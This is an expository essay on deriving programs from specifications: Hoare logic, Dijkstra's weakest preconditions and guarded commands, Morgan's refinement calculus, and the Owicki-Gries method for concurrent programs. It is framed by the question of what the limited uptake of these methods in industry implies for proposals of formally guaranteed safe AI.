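# Why deriving programs from specifications saw limited use in industry, and what that implies for AI safety with formal guarantees

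## Specifications, proofs and two ways to reach a correct program

In program derivation, a programmer calculates a program from a precise statement of what it must do, constructing the program and a proof of its correctness together. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued for this approach from the late 1960s, and over the next two decades he and others developed it for sequential programs and for programs in which several processes run at once. Program derivation is one of the formal methods, which *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) defines as the use of mathematically precise notations to specify systems and to reason about them. Some companies tried these methods, a few with good results, but most programmers continued to write code first and test it afterwards.

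Some researchers now propose related guarantees for the safety of AI systems. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, would pair an AI system with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. If proof stayed rare in ordinary programming for reasons that still hold, those reasons may also count against the AI proposals.

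### States, specifications and triples

A running program's state is defined here as the current values of its variables. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (2023) recommends viewing any computer system as a machine whose actions take it from one state to the next. A specification describes which states are acceptable, but not how the program reaches them. For a program that starts, runs and stops, the specification consists of a precondition, which the programmer may assume holds before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends.

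The standard notation comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who introduced it in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like {P} S {Q}, and it means that if P is true before the program S starts, then Q will be true when S finishes. A one-line example, in which the sign := gives a variable a new value:

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

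We can check this by replacing x with its new value, x + 1, in the postcondition. That gives x + 1 ≥ 1, which is the same as the precondition, x ≥ 0. Hoare made this substitution his rule for every assignment. The reasoning works backwards from the result the programmer wants to what must hold beforehand. Dijkstra later extended it to whole programs, calling it the weakest precondition.

A triple is useful only if its precondition and postcondition express what the programmer wants. Suppose someone wants a program that stores the sum of x and y in z, and writes the postcondition z = x + y. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare’s Logic*, point out that a program setting all three variables to zero satisfies this postcondition. To rule that program out, the specification can name the initial values x₀ and y₀ and require that z = x₀ + y₀, x = x₀ and y = y₀. Nobody would write the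 all-zero program by accident, but the mistake in the specification is easy to make, and a proof that a program meets the specification would not reveal it.

### Loops, invariants and termination

Assignments are easy. The difficulty in reasoning about programs comes mostly from loops, because nobody can say in advance how many times a loop will run. Hoare's own example divides x by y, both whole numbers and neither negative, by subtracting y over and over:

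```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient q goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. Both variables change, but 17 = r + 5q after every pass. The general statement x = r + y·q is an invariant of the loop because it is true at the start and every pass leaves it true.

Proving the program correct then means proving three logical statements, which logicians call proof obligations. The first is that the invariant holds at the start, which it does because r = x and q = 0. The second is that each pass preserves it, which is true because r decreases by the same amount that y·q increases. The third is that the result is right when the loop stops. The loop stops only when r < y, and x = r + y·q still holds, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. Together, the three proofs cover every pair of inputs,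 whereas a test covers only one. Hoare's full proof of this tiny program takes twelve lines, and he described it, like all formal proofs, as "excessively tedious".

Hoare stated his result with no precondition. The result holds even for y = 0, when the program subtracts zero for ever and never produces an answer, because a triple in Hoare's original sense covers only runs that end. To show that a run does end, the programmer needs a termination measure, a quantity that decreases with every pass and cannot decrease for ever. If y is at least 1, r is such a measure, because it falls by y each time and never drops below zero. The precondition should therefore require that y be at least 1. The idea of a termination measure is older than Hoare's work. As Apt and Olderog recount, Alan Turing asked in 1949 how one could check that a routine was right, and proposed that its programmer supply assertions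 to check one by one, together with a quantity that decreases until the machine stops.

None of these rules supplies the invariant x = r + y·q. Someone has to think of it, and for a less familiar program that can be the hardest step of the proof. Much of the case for deriving programs depends on when that step happens.

### Who checks the proof, and what nobody proves

The American computer scientist Robert Floyd set out the same ideas for flowcharts in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), two years before Hoare. He attached a statement to each arrow of the chart and gave, for each kind of box, the condition that the statements on its arrows must satisfy. He also saw that a machine could do much of this. The programmer would supply the statements at the entrances and one for each innermost loop, and the machine would fill in the rest and try to prove the resulting conditions.

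Automatic verifiers now work in roughly this way. *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (Grigore, 2010) describes the usual design, in which one component turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas and a solver then tries to prove them without human help. For statements beyond the reach of such solvers, people can use proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and the more recent Lean. A person guides the proof, and the software checks every step. Proof assistants can express far more than automatic solvers can, but they are slower to use. Their designers try to have a very small core of code check every step, so that a bug elsewhere cannot let a false theorem through.

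That core is one item in the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on but does not prove. Hoare said that his proofs held only if the implementation of the programming language obeyed his axioms. His example was a computer that adds 1 to the largest number it can store. Depending on the design, the program may halt without a result, or the result may stay at the largest number or wrap round to zero. A proof that assumes one of these conventions does not apply to a machine that uses another. Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove compilers and hardware correct too, so that only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in a program.

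The tools are also part of the trusted base. A bug in the component that generates the formulas can make a wrong program look proven. Grigore adds that the specialised procedures that make automatic solvers fast also greatly increase the amount of code one has to trust, unless the solver produces a proof that a small separate program can check.

The specification itself may also fail to capture what users need. Hoare claimed that his techniques apply if the user's intentions can be described rigorously. Jones and Thomas, who both think formal methods are essential for high-quality software, call it a huge challenge to argue that a specification meets its users' needs. Verified compilers and chips do not make that problem smaller.

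### Proving a finished program, or building program and proof together

Floyd started from an existing program and asked whether it met its specification. Hoare's division proof is also after-the-fact verification of this kind. Dijkstra (1968), in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, instead asked how to get from a specification to an algorithm that satisfies it. His reason was that somebody has to construct the algorithm anyway, so a method that begins once the algorithm exists leaves out most of the job.

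In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) argued that demanding a proof after a program is written only adds to the programmer's burden. He thought programmers should first ask what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program that fits it, because the needs of the proof narrow the choice of program. On this view, the programmer finds the invariant early and uses it to write the loop. If verification is left until afterwards, someone has to recover the invariant from finished code, and if that code is subtly wrong, there may be no suitable invariant to find.

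In Dijkstra's 1968 example, one process, the producer, puts items into a buffer while another, the consumer, takes them out. The consumer must never try to take an item from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduced a variable n for the number of items, so the requirement became n ≥ 0 at all times. Only adding or removing an item changes n. Adding one cannot break the requirement, since n ≥ 0 implies n + 1 ≥ 0, but removing one breaks it unless n ≥ 1 beforehand. Removal is therefore the program's only danger point, and the consumer must wait there whenever n = 0. Dijkstra conceded that anyone could have guessed this in so simple a case, but claimed that the same inspection would find every danger point when the requirement was complicated and guessing failed.

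He also noticed that building the program saved having to check it for other changes to n. Someone given the finished text would have to read all of it to make sure that no other line altered n, but the person who built it already knew that none did, because they had changed n exactly where the buffer changed.

Dijkstra was open about the limits of his approach. He denied that "deriving" a program was in any way automatic and expected it to take mathematical invention. Early readers told him that the last step of his own example still seemed to come out of a magician's box. His evidence that the approach worked on a large program was an operating system that could run several programs at once, which he and a handful of collaborators had built in Eindhoven. He published the article partly to answer people who doubted that they had proved the system free of flaws. This evidence was a small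 and exceptionally able team's account of its own work. In lecture notes on programming, Dijkstra admitted that his examples were many times smaller than the programs he cared about, and that this difference of scale was itself a main source of difficulty. Later, in *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*, he claimed effective proof methods only for "a great number of small programs".

Derivation and after-the-fact verification use the same triples and invariants but differ in the order of work. Apt and Olderog observe that Hoare's logic leads people to write the precondition and postcondition first and then look for a program that satisfies them. Hoare developed a program for finding prime numbers this way in 1972.

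### Why it seemed urgent

In October 1968 NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany, to discuss what was going wrong with large software projects. The standard example was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new range of computers. One participant, quoted in the conference report *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), said the head of IBM had put its cost at over 50 million dollars a year during preparation and the work involved at no less than 5,000 man-years. A position paper by the same participant and one other described a widening gap between ambitions and achievements, at a time when lives were beginning to depend on software. Hoare estimated the next year that testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, so a method that prevented errors had an obvious appeal.

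The phrase "software crisis" became attached to this meeting, but participants disagreed about whether there was one. Many histories nonetheless treat the phrase as the verdict of the whole industry. One participant, who worked among large installations running OS/360, was disturbed by the gloom and reported that people were getting their work done more cheaply than ever. Another disliked the word "crisis" and said that payroll and sorting programs had no such trouble. The historian Thomas Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra’s Crisis*, finds that 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to the programming language Algol or its offshoots, that nobody who managed business programming for a company attended, and that the idea of a crisis spread mainly through Dijkstra's 1972 lecture. Hellige (2006) also calls the usual description greatly exaggerated.

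If Haigh is right, the people who wrote compilers and operating systems felt the crisis most keenly, and they were also the ones proposing a mathematical solution. The far larger number who wrote business programs may never have felt the need for one.

Dijkstra predicted in 1972 that, before the decade ended, programmers would be able to build systems as hard as the hardest of 1972 with a few per cent of the labour, and that these systems would be virtually free of bugs. Hoare's 1969 forecast was more cautious and has held up better. He thought that proofs of substantial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques existed, and would not be easy even then. But he expected the rising cost of errors to make proofs worthwhile eventually.

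### What needs explaining

Industry did try these methods. From the early 1980s until 1993, for instance, IBM worked with Oxford University on formal specifications for parts of CICS, a transaction system that banks and retailers relied on, and the collaboration won a Queen's Award in 1992. Jones and Thomas report that when four people connected with the work met again in 2011, they found little trace of the notation still in use at the IBM laboratory. We therefore need to explain why adoption stayed limited, and sometimes lapsed, even where the methods appeared to have worked.

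An answer has to keep apart three activities that people often run together:

- In hand derivation, a person calculates the program from its specification on paper, and no machine checks the steps.
- In tool-supported refinement, developers begin with an abstract formal specification and replace it, stage by stage, with something more concrete that still meets every requirement of the version before. Software generates the proof obligations for each stage and helps to discharge them.
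- In after-the-fact verification, the code already exists, and a team, often a different one, sets out to prove things about it.

Deriving a program from a specification and verifying it after it is written cost different amounts and fail for different reasons. When Britain's nuclear regulator required formal verification of the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor, the code had already been written without a formal specification. The analysis ran from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and occupied more than 80 people at its peak. A review by the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to translating the specification documents into formal notation by hand. This is evidence about verifying code late. It is very weak evidence against derivation, which starts from a formal specification, and if anything it supports Dijkstra's complaint about leaving the proof until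 last.

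## How a sequential program is derived from its specification

Hoare's rules let a programmer check a loop once somebody has written it and found its invariant. In the mid-1970s Dijkstra reversed this reasoning to calculate parts of the program. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, presented a small programming language and what he called a calculus for it. He meant "calculus" as in "integral calculus", because applying the rules successfully gives a correct program but no procedure guarantees success. His book *A Discipline of Programming* followed in 1976.

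### Commands with guards

A guarded command is a list of statements with a condition, the guard, in front. The machine may run the statements only when the guard is true. Dijkstra built two constructs from guarded commands. In an if … fi, the machine picks one command whose guard is true and runs it, and if no guard is true the program aborts. In a do … od, it keeps picking and running commands until no guard is true, and then the loop ends. This program finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers X and Y:

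```
u, v := X, Y;
do u > v → u := u − v
 ▯ v > u → v := v − u
od
```

Starting from 12 and 18, the program goes to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6. Both guards are now false, and the answer is 6.

Dijkstra came to this notation from concurrent programs. He had noticed that the program above could also describe two processes, one repeatedly subtracting v from u and the other u from v. Each process waits whenever its subtraction would give zero or a negative number. It waits while its guard is false, just as the consumer in his 1968 example waits while the buffer is empty. The processes are stuck if every guard is false, which is the condition for a sequential program to finish.

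Guards may overlap. The next program sets m to the larger of x and y, and if they are equal the machine may run either command:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
 ▯ y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before he took nondeterministic programs seriously. He had worked mostly on machines with little self-checking, where a program that behaved differently on two runs usually meant a hardware fault. But the calculus depended on allowing nondeterminism, because a programmer could then derive each command and its guard separately, without deciding which command runs when two guards are both true.

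### Weakest preconditions

For a program S and a postcondition R, the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees S will stop with R true. The triple {x ≥ 100} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is correct, but its precondition excludes many starting values that would also lead to x ≥ 1. The weakest precondition is x ≥ 0. Unlike Hoare's original triples, wp also guarantees termination.

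Dijkstra defined his language by giving the weakest precondition of each construct:

- The statement skip does nothing, so wp(skip, R) = R.
- For an assignment, wp(x := E, R) is R with E substituted for x, as in Hoare's rule.
- For a sequence, wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)). The calculation starts at the end of the program and works back.
- For a choice between S₁ with guard B₁ and S₂ with guard B₂, the weakest precondition is (B₁ or B₂) and (B₁ ⇒ wp(S₁, R)) and (B₂ ⇒ wp(S₂, R)). At least one guard must be true, and every command that the machine might pick must lead to R.

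For example, suppose the sequence x := x + 1; x := 2x must satisfy the postcondition x ≥ 10. Substituting 2x for x gives 2x ≥ 10, and substituting x + 1 for x in that gives 2(x + 1) ≥ 10, so the program works exactly when x ≥ 4 initially.

The weakest precondition of a loop is harder to define, because the number of passes is unknown. Let H₀ mean that the postcondition R is true and every guard is false. For each k above zero, let Hₖ hold if H₀ holds, or if some guard is true and one pass is certain to reach a state where Hₖ₋₁ holds. If Hₖ holds, the loop stops with R true after at most k passes. The loop's weakest precondition is that Hₖ holds for some k. For the loop do x > 0 → x := x − 1 od and the postcondition x = 0, H₀ is x = 0, H₁ is x = 0 or x = 1, and Hₖ is 0 ≤ x ≤ k. The weakest precondition is therefore x ≥ 0.

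Finding a pattern like this is impractical for most loops, so programmers use a theorem that Dijkstra stated alongside the definition. It requires an invariant P and an integer measure t. Suppose that whenever P and at least one guard are true, t is not negative, and every command the machine could run next keeps P true and reduces t by at least 1. Then a loop that starts with P true will stop, with P still true and every guard false.

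A programmer can also use wp to find a guard. To set m to the larger of x and y, the postcondition R is that m equals x or y, and that m ≥ x and m ≥ y. An obvious candidate is m := x. Substituting x for m in R gives

(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y,

which simplifies to x ≥ y. The command is right exactly when x ≥ y, so that condition becomes its guard. An if … fi with this command alone would abort whenever x < y, so the programmer adds m := y, whose guard comes out as y ≥ x. One of the two guards is always true, and the program is complete.

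### Deriving an integer square root

A slightly larger example is the whole-number square root, the largest whole number whose square does not exceed N. Dijkstra derived a program for it in his 1976 book, and several later authors have used it to show their own methods. The precondition is that N is a whole number and N ≥ 0. The postcondition is

r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ N < (r + 1)².

The program may change r but not N, so it cannot cheat by setting both to zero.

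The postcondition places N between two squares whose roots are next to each other. Making that true in one step is hard. It is easy to find two squares with N somewhere between them if their roots may be far apart. The programmer therefore replaces r + 1 by a new variable q and takes as invariant

P: 0 ≤ r < q and r² ≤ N < q².

If q = r + 1, then P is the postcondition. The loop should therefore continue while q ≠ r + 1, and it must bring r and q closer together while keeping P true. The distance q − r is a natural measure of progress, and P implies that it is above zero.

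P is easy to make true at the start by setting r to 0 and q to N + 1, since 0² ≤ N and (N + 1)² > N.

Each pass must now reduce q − r. Inside the loop r < q and q ≠ r + 1, so there is at least one whole number strictly between them. Call it p. Moving r up to p or moving q down to p would reduce the distance, and the programmer calculates when each move is safe. Substituting p for r in P gives

0 ≤ p < q and p² ≤ N < q².

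P and the choice of p already imply everything here except p² ≤ N, so that is the guard for r := p. Substituting p for q in the same way leaves only N < p², which is the guard for q := p. One of these guards must be true, so the choice between the two assignments cannot abort.

Any p between r and q would give a correct program. Halfway is a good choice because it roughly halves the distance each time. Writing div for division that drops the remainder, the finished program is:

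```
r, q := 0, N + 1;
do q ≠ r + 1 →
    p := (r + q) div 2;
    if p² ≤ N → r := p
     ▯ N < p² → q := p
    fi
od
```

For N = 10 it takes four passes:

| r | q | q − r | p | p² | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 25 | q := 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | r := 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | r := 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | q := 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | | | stop, with r = 3 |

### Which steps needed invention

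The derivation has nine proof obligations, for a program with four assignments. One could group them differently and get another total.

| Step | Where it came from | Proof obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace r + 1 by q to get P | Invented | P and q = r + 1 give the postcondition |
| Loop while q ≠ r + 1 | Follows from the previous step | None |
| Start with r = 0 and q = N + 1 | Invented, but easily | P is true at the start |
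| Use q − r as the measure | Invented, but easily | It is never negative |
| Set p to (r + q) div 2 | Invented | p lies strictly between r and q |
| r := p if p² ≤ N | Guard calculated | P stays true; q − r falls |
| q := p if N < p² | Guard calculated | P stays true; q − r falls |
| Combine the two commands | Routine | One guard is always true |

Each obligation takes a line or two of school algebra. The hard part was the new variable q, which no rule produced. Dijkstra wrote that he did this research partly to learn how much of programming was formal routine and how much needed invention. He concluded that designing a choice was now fairly straightforward, but that a loop still required "the invention" of an invariant and a measure. He also denied that all programs should be developed this way.

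Years of teaching the method did little to change this assessment. In *Programming from Specifications*, a textbook that grew out of courses at Oxford, the computer scientist Carroll Morgan (1990) told readers that applying the rules would become routine with practice but that finding invariants was "always a fresh challenge". He also worked through the square root example and pointed out that its postcondition can be split in other ways. One option is to keep only r² ≤ N as the invariant and count r up from zero while (r + 1)² ≤ N. That program is simpler, and for N = 10 it needs three passes, while the halving program needs four. For N = 1,000,000 it needs 1,000 passes, while the halving program needs about 20. Both programs are correct, so the proof is no basis for choosing between them.

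Binary search also makes derivation look easier than it is, because anyone who knows the algorithm can see where the derivation is going. A better test is a problem on which the first invariant fails. Morgan included one in a later chapter, where the task is to find the largest rectangle that fits under a bar chart. His first loop moved along the bars and kept the best area so far. The loop body required the current bar to be no taller than any earlier one, and nothing the body was allowed to change could make that true. He added the condition to the invariant and started again. According to Morgan, programmers usually see what is missing from an invariant only after a first attempt has failed. The calculation showed him exactly which condition was missing, which a failed test would not have done, but he still had to decide what to do about it.

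### The refinement calculus

In the derivation above, the specification was a pair of formulas and the program was code, but the parts not yet written were described only in the accompanying prose. The refinement calculus adds specifications to the programming language, so a half-finished program can also be written precisely. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, credit the idea to the Finnish computer scientist Ralph-Johan Back, who set it out in his 1978 thesis. Joseph Morris and Morgan each arrived at similar extensions of it in the late 1980s. Back and Joakim von Wright later wrote a full mathematical treatment, *Refinement Calculus* (1998).

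The new construct is the specification statement, written w:[pre, post]. It means: if pre is true, change only the variables in w, and stop with post true. If pre is false, anything may happen, including a run that never ends. The square-root problem becomes

r:[N ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ N < (r + 1)²].

No ordinary computer can run this line, but it has a weakest precondition like any other statement. In the simplest case, where post does not mention the starting values of variables, wp(w:[pre, post], R) is true when pre is true and post implies R for every value of w.

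Because specifications and code share one language, a single relation can compare them. T refines S, written S ⊑ T, if wp(S, R) implies wp(T, R) for every postcondition R. T then guarantees everything S guarantees, so it can replace S anywhere. For example, the specification y:[0 ≤ x ≤ 100, y² = x] allows either square root of x. Adding y ≥ 0 to the postcondition refines it, because the user learns more about the result. Dropping the upper limit on x also refines it, because the program must work in more cases. Morgan compares a specification to a contract between a client and a programmer, in which a refinement is any change that cannot leave the client worse off.

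Programmers rarely work from the definition. They use laws that others have already proved from it:

| Law | Refinement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre′, post] | pre implies pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, post′] | post′ implies post |
| Assignment | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w := E | pre implies post with E substituted for w |
| Sequence | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, mid]; w:[mid, post] | None |
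| Loop | w:[P, P and not B] ⊑ do B → w:[P and B, P and 0 ≤ t < t₀] od | None |

In the loop law, t₀ is the value of the measure t before the pass. This form of the sequence law applies only if mid and post do not refer to starting values.

Two steps of the square-root derivation show how the laws work. After the programmer has introduced q and strengthened the postcondition, the task is

r, q:[N ≥ 0, P and q = r + 1].

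The sequence law, with P as the halfway condition, splits the task into

r, q:[N ≥ 0, P]; r, q:[P, P and q = r + 1].

The assignment law turns the part before the semicolon into r, q := 0, N + 1. The part after it already has the shape that the loop law needs, with q ≠ r + 1 as B and q − r as t, and it becomes

do q ≠ r + 1 → r, q:[P and q ≠ r + 1, P and 0 ≤ q − r < q₀ − r₀] od.

The result is part code and part specification. Only the loop body remains to be written, and its specification lists everything the programmer may assume and must achieve.

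Every intermediate version in such a derivation is correct, but usually none runs until the last specification has been replaced by code. *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes writing programs so that every version runs and is correct for more inputs than the one before. Its square-root program starts as x := 0, which is correct only when the input is 0. The next version handles perfect squares, and the last handles every input. This is closer to how most people program, and it gives them something to run and show to others from the start.

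### Dead ends

The loop law has no condition attached, so it applies even if a programmer chooses a useless invariant or a measure that nothing can reduce. The mistake then shows up in the specification of the loop body, which no code can satisfy. Morgan and colleagues call such specifications miracles. In their example, a programmer has to set x to 0 and wrongly decides that the last statement will be x := y. The specification left for the earlier code requires y = 0 but allows only x to change.

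Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, repeat Shaoying Liu's objection that Morgan's laws let a programmer refine a specification that code can satisfy into one that it cannot, and ask whether this is a feature or a bug. The 1988 collection shows that it was deliberate. Checking at every step that a solution still exists would require extra proofs, most of them obvious. Omitting the check cannot lead to a wrong program, because a specification that no code can satisfy, called a miracle, never becomes code. In the textbook's words, dead ends "lose time, but not human life". This is a good defence of the laws' soundness, but it is less reassuring to a programmer with a deadline, who may discover a bad decision only several steps after making it.

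Clerical errors are a separate danger. Wouter Swierstra, who has built refinement tools, observes in *Calculating correct programs* that long derivations on paper take a lot of bookkeeping, that mistakes are easy to make, and that someone still has to copy the result into a real programming language. Later software does much of this bookkeeping. In *A Mechanized Theory of Program Refinement*, Sall, Peschanski and Chailloux (2019) develop the same square-root program in the proof assistant Rocq, which generates the proof obligations for each of four refinement steps.

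### Refining parts separately

Once the loop body of the square-root program has its own specification, a colleague could write the body without seeing the rest of the program. This is safe because the language's constructs are monotonic, meaning that replacing one part of a program with a refinement of that part always refines the whole.

Refining one part of a sequence refines the whole sequence. Suppose T′ refines T, so that wp(T, R) implies wp(T′, R) for every postcondition R. S can achieve a weaker condition from every starting state where it can achieve a stronger one. Hence wp(S, wp(T, R)) implies wp(S, wp(T′, R)), which means that `S; T′` refines `S; T`. Similar arguments cover choices and loops. A large derivation can therefore be split into small ones, without proving the whole program again each time a part is refined. The industrial B method and its successor Event-B also work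 by stepwise refinement.

Monotonicity fails when one variable has two names. The programs `x := 0; y := 1` and `y := 1; x := 0` have the same effect, so each refines the other. But if each is the body of a procedure with parameters x and y, and a caller passes the same variable for both, the first leaves that variable at 1 and the second leaves it at 0. Morgan and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting how procedures receive their parameters. In languages that use pointers freely, two names often refer to the same memory, and a programmer has to rule this out before treating the parts of a program separately.

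### Changing the data

The refinements so far have changed only a program's instructions, but data refinement also changes how the program stores its information. The 1988 collection gives the example of a small module that averages numbers. Its abstract version keeps every number in a bag, which is like a set but can contain the same value more than once. One operation empties the bag, another adds a number r to it, and a third returns the average or reports an error if the bag is empty.

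Storing every number is wasteful. The concrete version keeps only a total s and a count n, and a formula called the abstraction invariant links them to the bag b:

s = the sum of the numbers in b, and n = how many there are.

The new operations follow from this formula. Emptying the bag becomes s, n := 0, 0. Adding r becomes s, n := s + r, n + 1. The average is s/n, with an error if n = 0. Programs that use the module work as before.

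Morgan and Gardiner give a general rule for calculating such replacements. An abstract operation has a precondition and a postcondition about b. The new precondition requires that some bag match the current s and n and satisfy the old precondition, and the new postcondition has the same form. They prove that the result is the most general possible, so a programmer who uses the rule loses no options. The inventive step is choosing the abstraction invariant, and this choice limits what the module can compute. If users later want the median as well as the average, s and n do not contain enough information to compute it, so the module needs a different representation.

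### What the calculus leaves out

A derivation starts from a specification, but the calculus offers no way to find one. Most of Morgan's textbook supplies the specification with the exercise, but a late chapter takes up the problem of finding one for an electronic mail system, with operations for sending a message, listing those that have arrived and reading one. A short description in English does not settle whether people can write to themselves, what happens if someone asks for a message that does not exist, or whether reading a message deletes other recipients' copies. Even after specifying the system formally, Morgan found several tempting changes to the design that "would sooner or later prove disastrous". The calculus helped by showing whether one version of the system refined another, but it could not show that either was the mail system people needed.

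Weakest preconditions describe what a program achieves and whether it stops, but not how long it takes. Morgan and colleagues also leave limits on time and memory out of their specifications. Under the refinement order, the square-root program that takes 1,000 passes is therefore as good as the one that takes 20. A programmer who wants the faster one has to use other knowledge when choosing the invariant.

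The textbook also assumes that whole numbers are available in code, an assumption it calls "idealised". Hoare's warning about the largest number a computer can store applies even to the square root program. Suppose a programmer copies the derived program into a language with 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, and runs it with N = 100,000. On the first pass p is 50,000, so p² is 2.5 billion, which is too large to store. If the arithmetic wraps round, p² comes out negative, the test p² ≤ N succeeds and r becomes 50,000. After that r can only grow, so the program can't reach the right answer, 316. Every step of the derivation was valid for ideal whole numbers. To get a correct program for this machine, someone must include the size limit in the specification and prove that no intermediate result exceeds it.

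Most programmers build on existing code. In their square-root derivation, Morgan and colleagues assume that no square-root function is available. If one were, the derivation would shrink to a single assignment. The calculus can use existing code, since a programmer may treat a procedure call as a use of the procedure's specification and ignore the code inside. But somebody must have written that specification and shown that the procedure meets it. If a library comes with only a manual and some examples, the programmer must either do that work first or trust the library without proof.

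## How the Owicki-Gries method handles concurrent programs

In a sequential program, a variable keeps its value until the program changes it, and Hoare's rules and Dijkstra's calculus both depend on this. A concurrent program has several processes that run at the same time and may share variables. After one process makes a condition true, another may change a variable and make it false before the first process takes its next step.

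In a small example from Apt and Olderog, x starts at 0. The program x := x + 1; x := x + 1 ends with x = 2, and so does the program x := 2. Each is easy to prove correct on its own. If they run in parallel, x can end as 2, 3 or 4, depending on when x := 2 runs. If it runs between the two additions, the result is 3.

Testing can easily miss such errors. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a mistake may show up in only a few. Hoare gave a partial solution in 1972. If no process changes a variable that another one uses, a programmer can simply combine their separate proofs, but processes that cooperate usually have to share variables that change.

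Susan Owicki found a way to handle shared variables in her 1975 doctoral thesis at Cornell University, which she wrote under David Gries. The method, as Owicki and Gries (1976) describe it in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, has three stages:

1. Write an assertion before and after every atomic step of each process. A step is atomic if no other process can act while it is happening.
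2. Prove each process correct with Hoare's rules, as if it were running alone.
3. Prove interference freedom, which means that no step of one process can make false an assertion in another process's proof.

For a step T in one process and an assertion R in another, the third stage requires

{R and pre(T)} T {R},

where pre(T) is the assertion written before T. For example, x := x + 1 cannot make x ≥ y false, but it can make x = y false. If every check succeeds and all the preconditions hold at the start, then all the postconditions hold when the processes have finished.

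Owicki and Gries contrasted this check with the usual informal argument, in which someone imagines one process acting and then another, and easily misses a case. The check compares a step with a written assertion, so nobody has to imagine the processes running.

### Adding 1 and adding 2

Suppose process A performs x := x + 1 and process B performs x := x + 2, each as one atomic step. If x starts at 0, it should end at 3.

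The obvious assertions are {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} for A and {x = 0} x := x + 2 {x = 2} for B. Each triple is correct if its process runs alone. But if B goes first, x is 2 when A starts, and A's precondition is false. Someone who skipped the interference check and combined the two postconditions would conclude that x is both 1 and 2.

The solution is to weaken the assertions so that each one allows for the other process having already run:

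```
A: {x = 0 or x = 2}  x := x + 1  {x = 1 or x = 3}
B: {x = 0 or x = 1}  x := x + 2  {x = 2 or x = 3}
```

Each process is still correct alone, since adding 1 to 0 or 2 gives 1 or 3, and adding 2 to 0 or 1 gives 2 or 3. There are four interference checks. In each, x must satisfy both the assertion and the precondition of the other process's step, which leaves only one possible value:

| Assertion | Step of the other process | x before | x after |
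|---|---|---|---|
| A's precondition: x = 0 or x = 2 | x := x + 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A's postcondition: x = 1 or x = 3 | x := x + 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B's precondition: x = 0 or x = 1 | x := x + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B's postcondition: x = 2 or x = 3 | x := x + 1 | 2 | 3 |

In every row the new value satisfies the assertion, so the proofs are interference-free. Both preconditions are true when x = 0. Both postconditions are true at the end, so x must be 3, the only value that satisfies both.

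The checks would fail without the precondition of the interfering step. In the first row, A's precondition also allows x = 2, and adding 2 would give 4. B's precondition excludes this case, because x = 2 means B has already run.

### Adding 1 twice

Now suppose that B also performs x := x + 1. The program always ends with x = 2, but *The Proof Method of Owicki & Gries* (Hannemann and Bredereke, 2004) shows that assertions about x alone cannot prove it. Both preconditions must hold at x = 0, because the program starts there. Either process, run alone from x = 0, ends with x = 1, so both postconditions must hold at x = 1. Together, they therefore cannot imply that x = 2.

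*Owicki-Gries Logic for Timestamp Semantics* (Abe, 2025) explains that this is because the assertions no longer contain enough information about what has happened. When one process added 1 and the other added 2, the value of x showed which of them had run, but when both add 1, x = 1 shows only that one of them has run.

Owicki and Gries solve this with auxiliary variables, which a programmer adds to the program only for the sake of the proof. Let a be 0 before A has run and 1 afterwards, and let b do the same for B. Each process updates its own auxiliary variable in the same atomic step as x:

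```
A: {a = 0 and x = a + b}  x, a := x + 1, 1  {a = 1 and x = a + b}
B: {b = 0 and x = a + b}  x, b := x + 1, 1  {b = 1 and x = a + b}
```

Hannemann and Bredereke use longer assertions that list the cases one by one, but the idea is the same.

A's step adds 1 to x and changes a from 0 to 1, so both sides of x = a + b increase by 1 and the equation stays true. This proves A correct on its own, and the same reasoning works for B.

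The proof again requires four interference checks. B's step starts with b = 0, adds 1 to both sides of x = a + b, and leaves a unchanged, so it preserves A's precondition and postcondition. The two checks on B's assertions are the same with a and b exchanged. All three variables start at 0, which makes both preconditions true. At the end a = 1, b = 1 and x = a + b, so x = 2.

The programmer can now delete a and b. They appear only in assignments to themselves, so they cannot affect any test in the program or the value of x, and the result x = 2 does not involve them. Deleting them leaves the original program, and the proof still applies to it.

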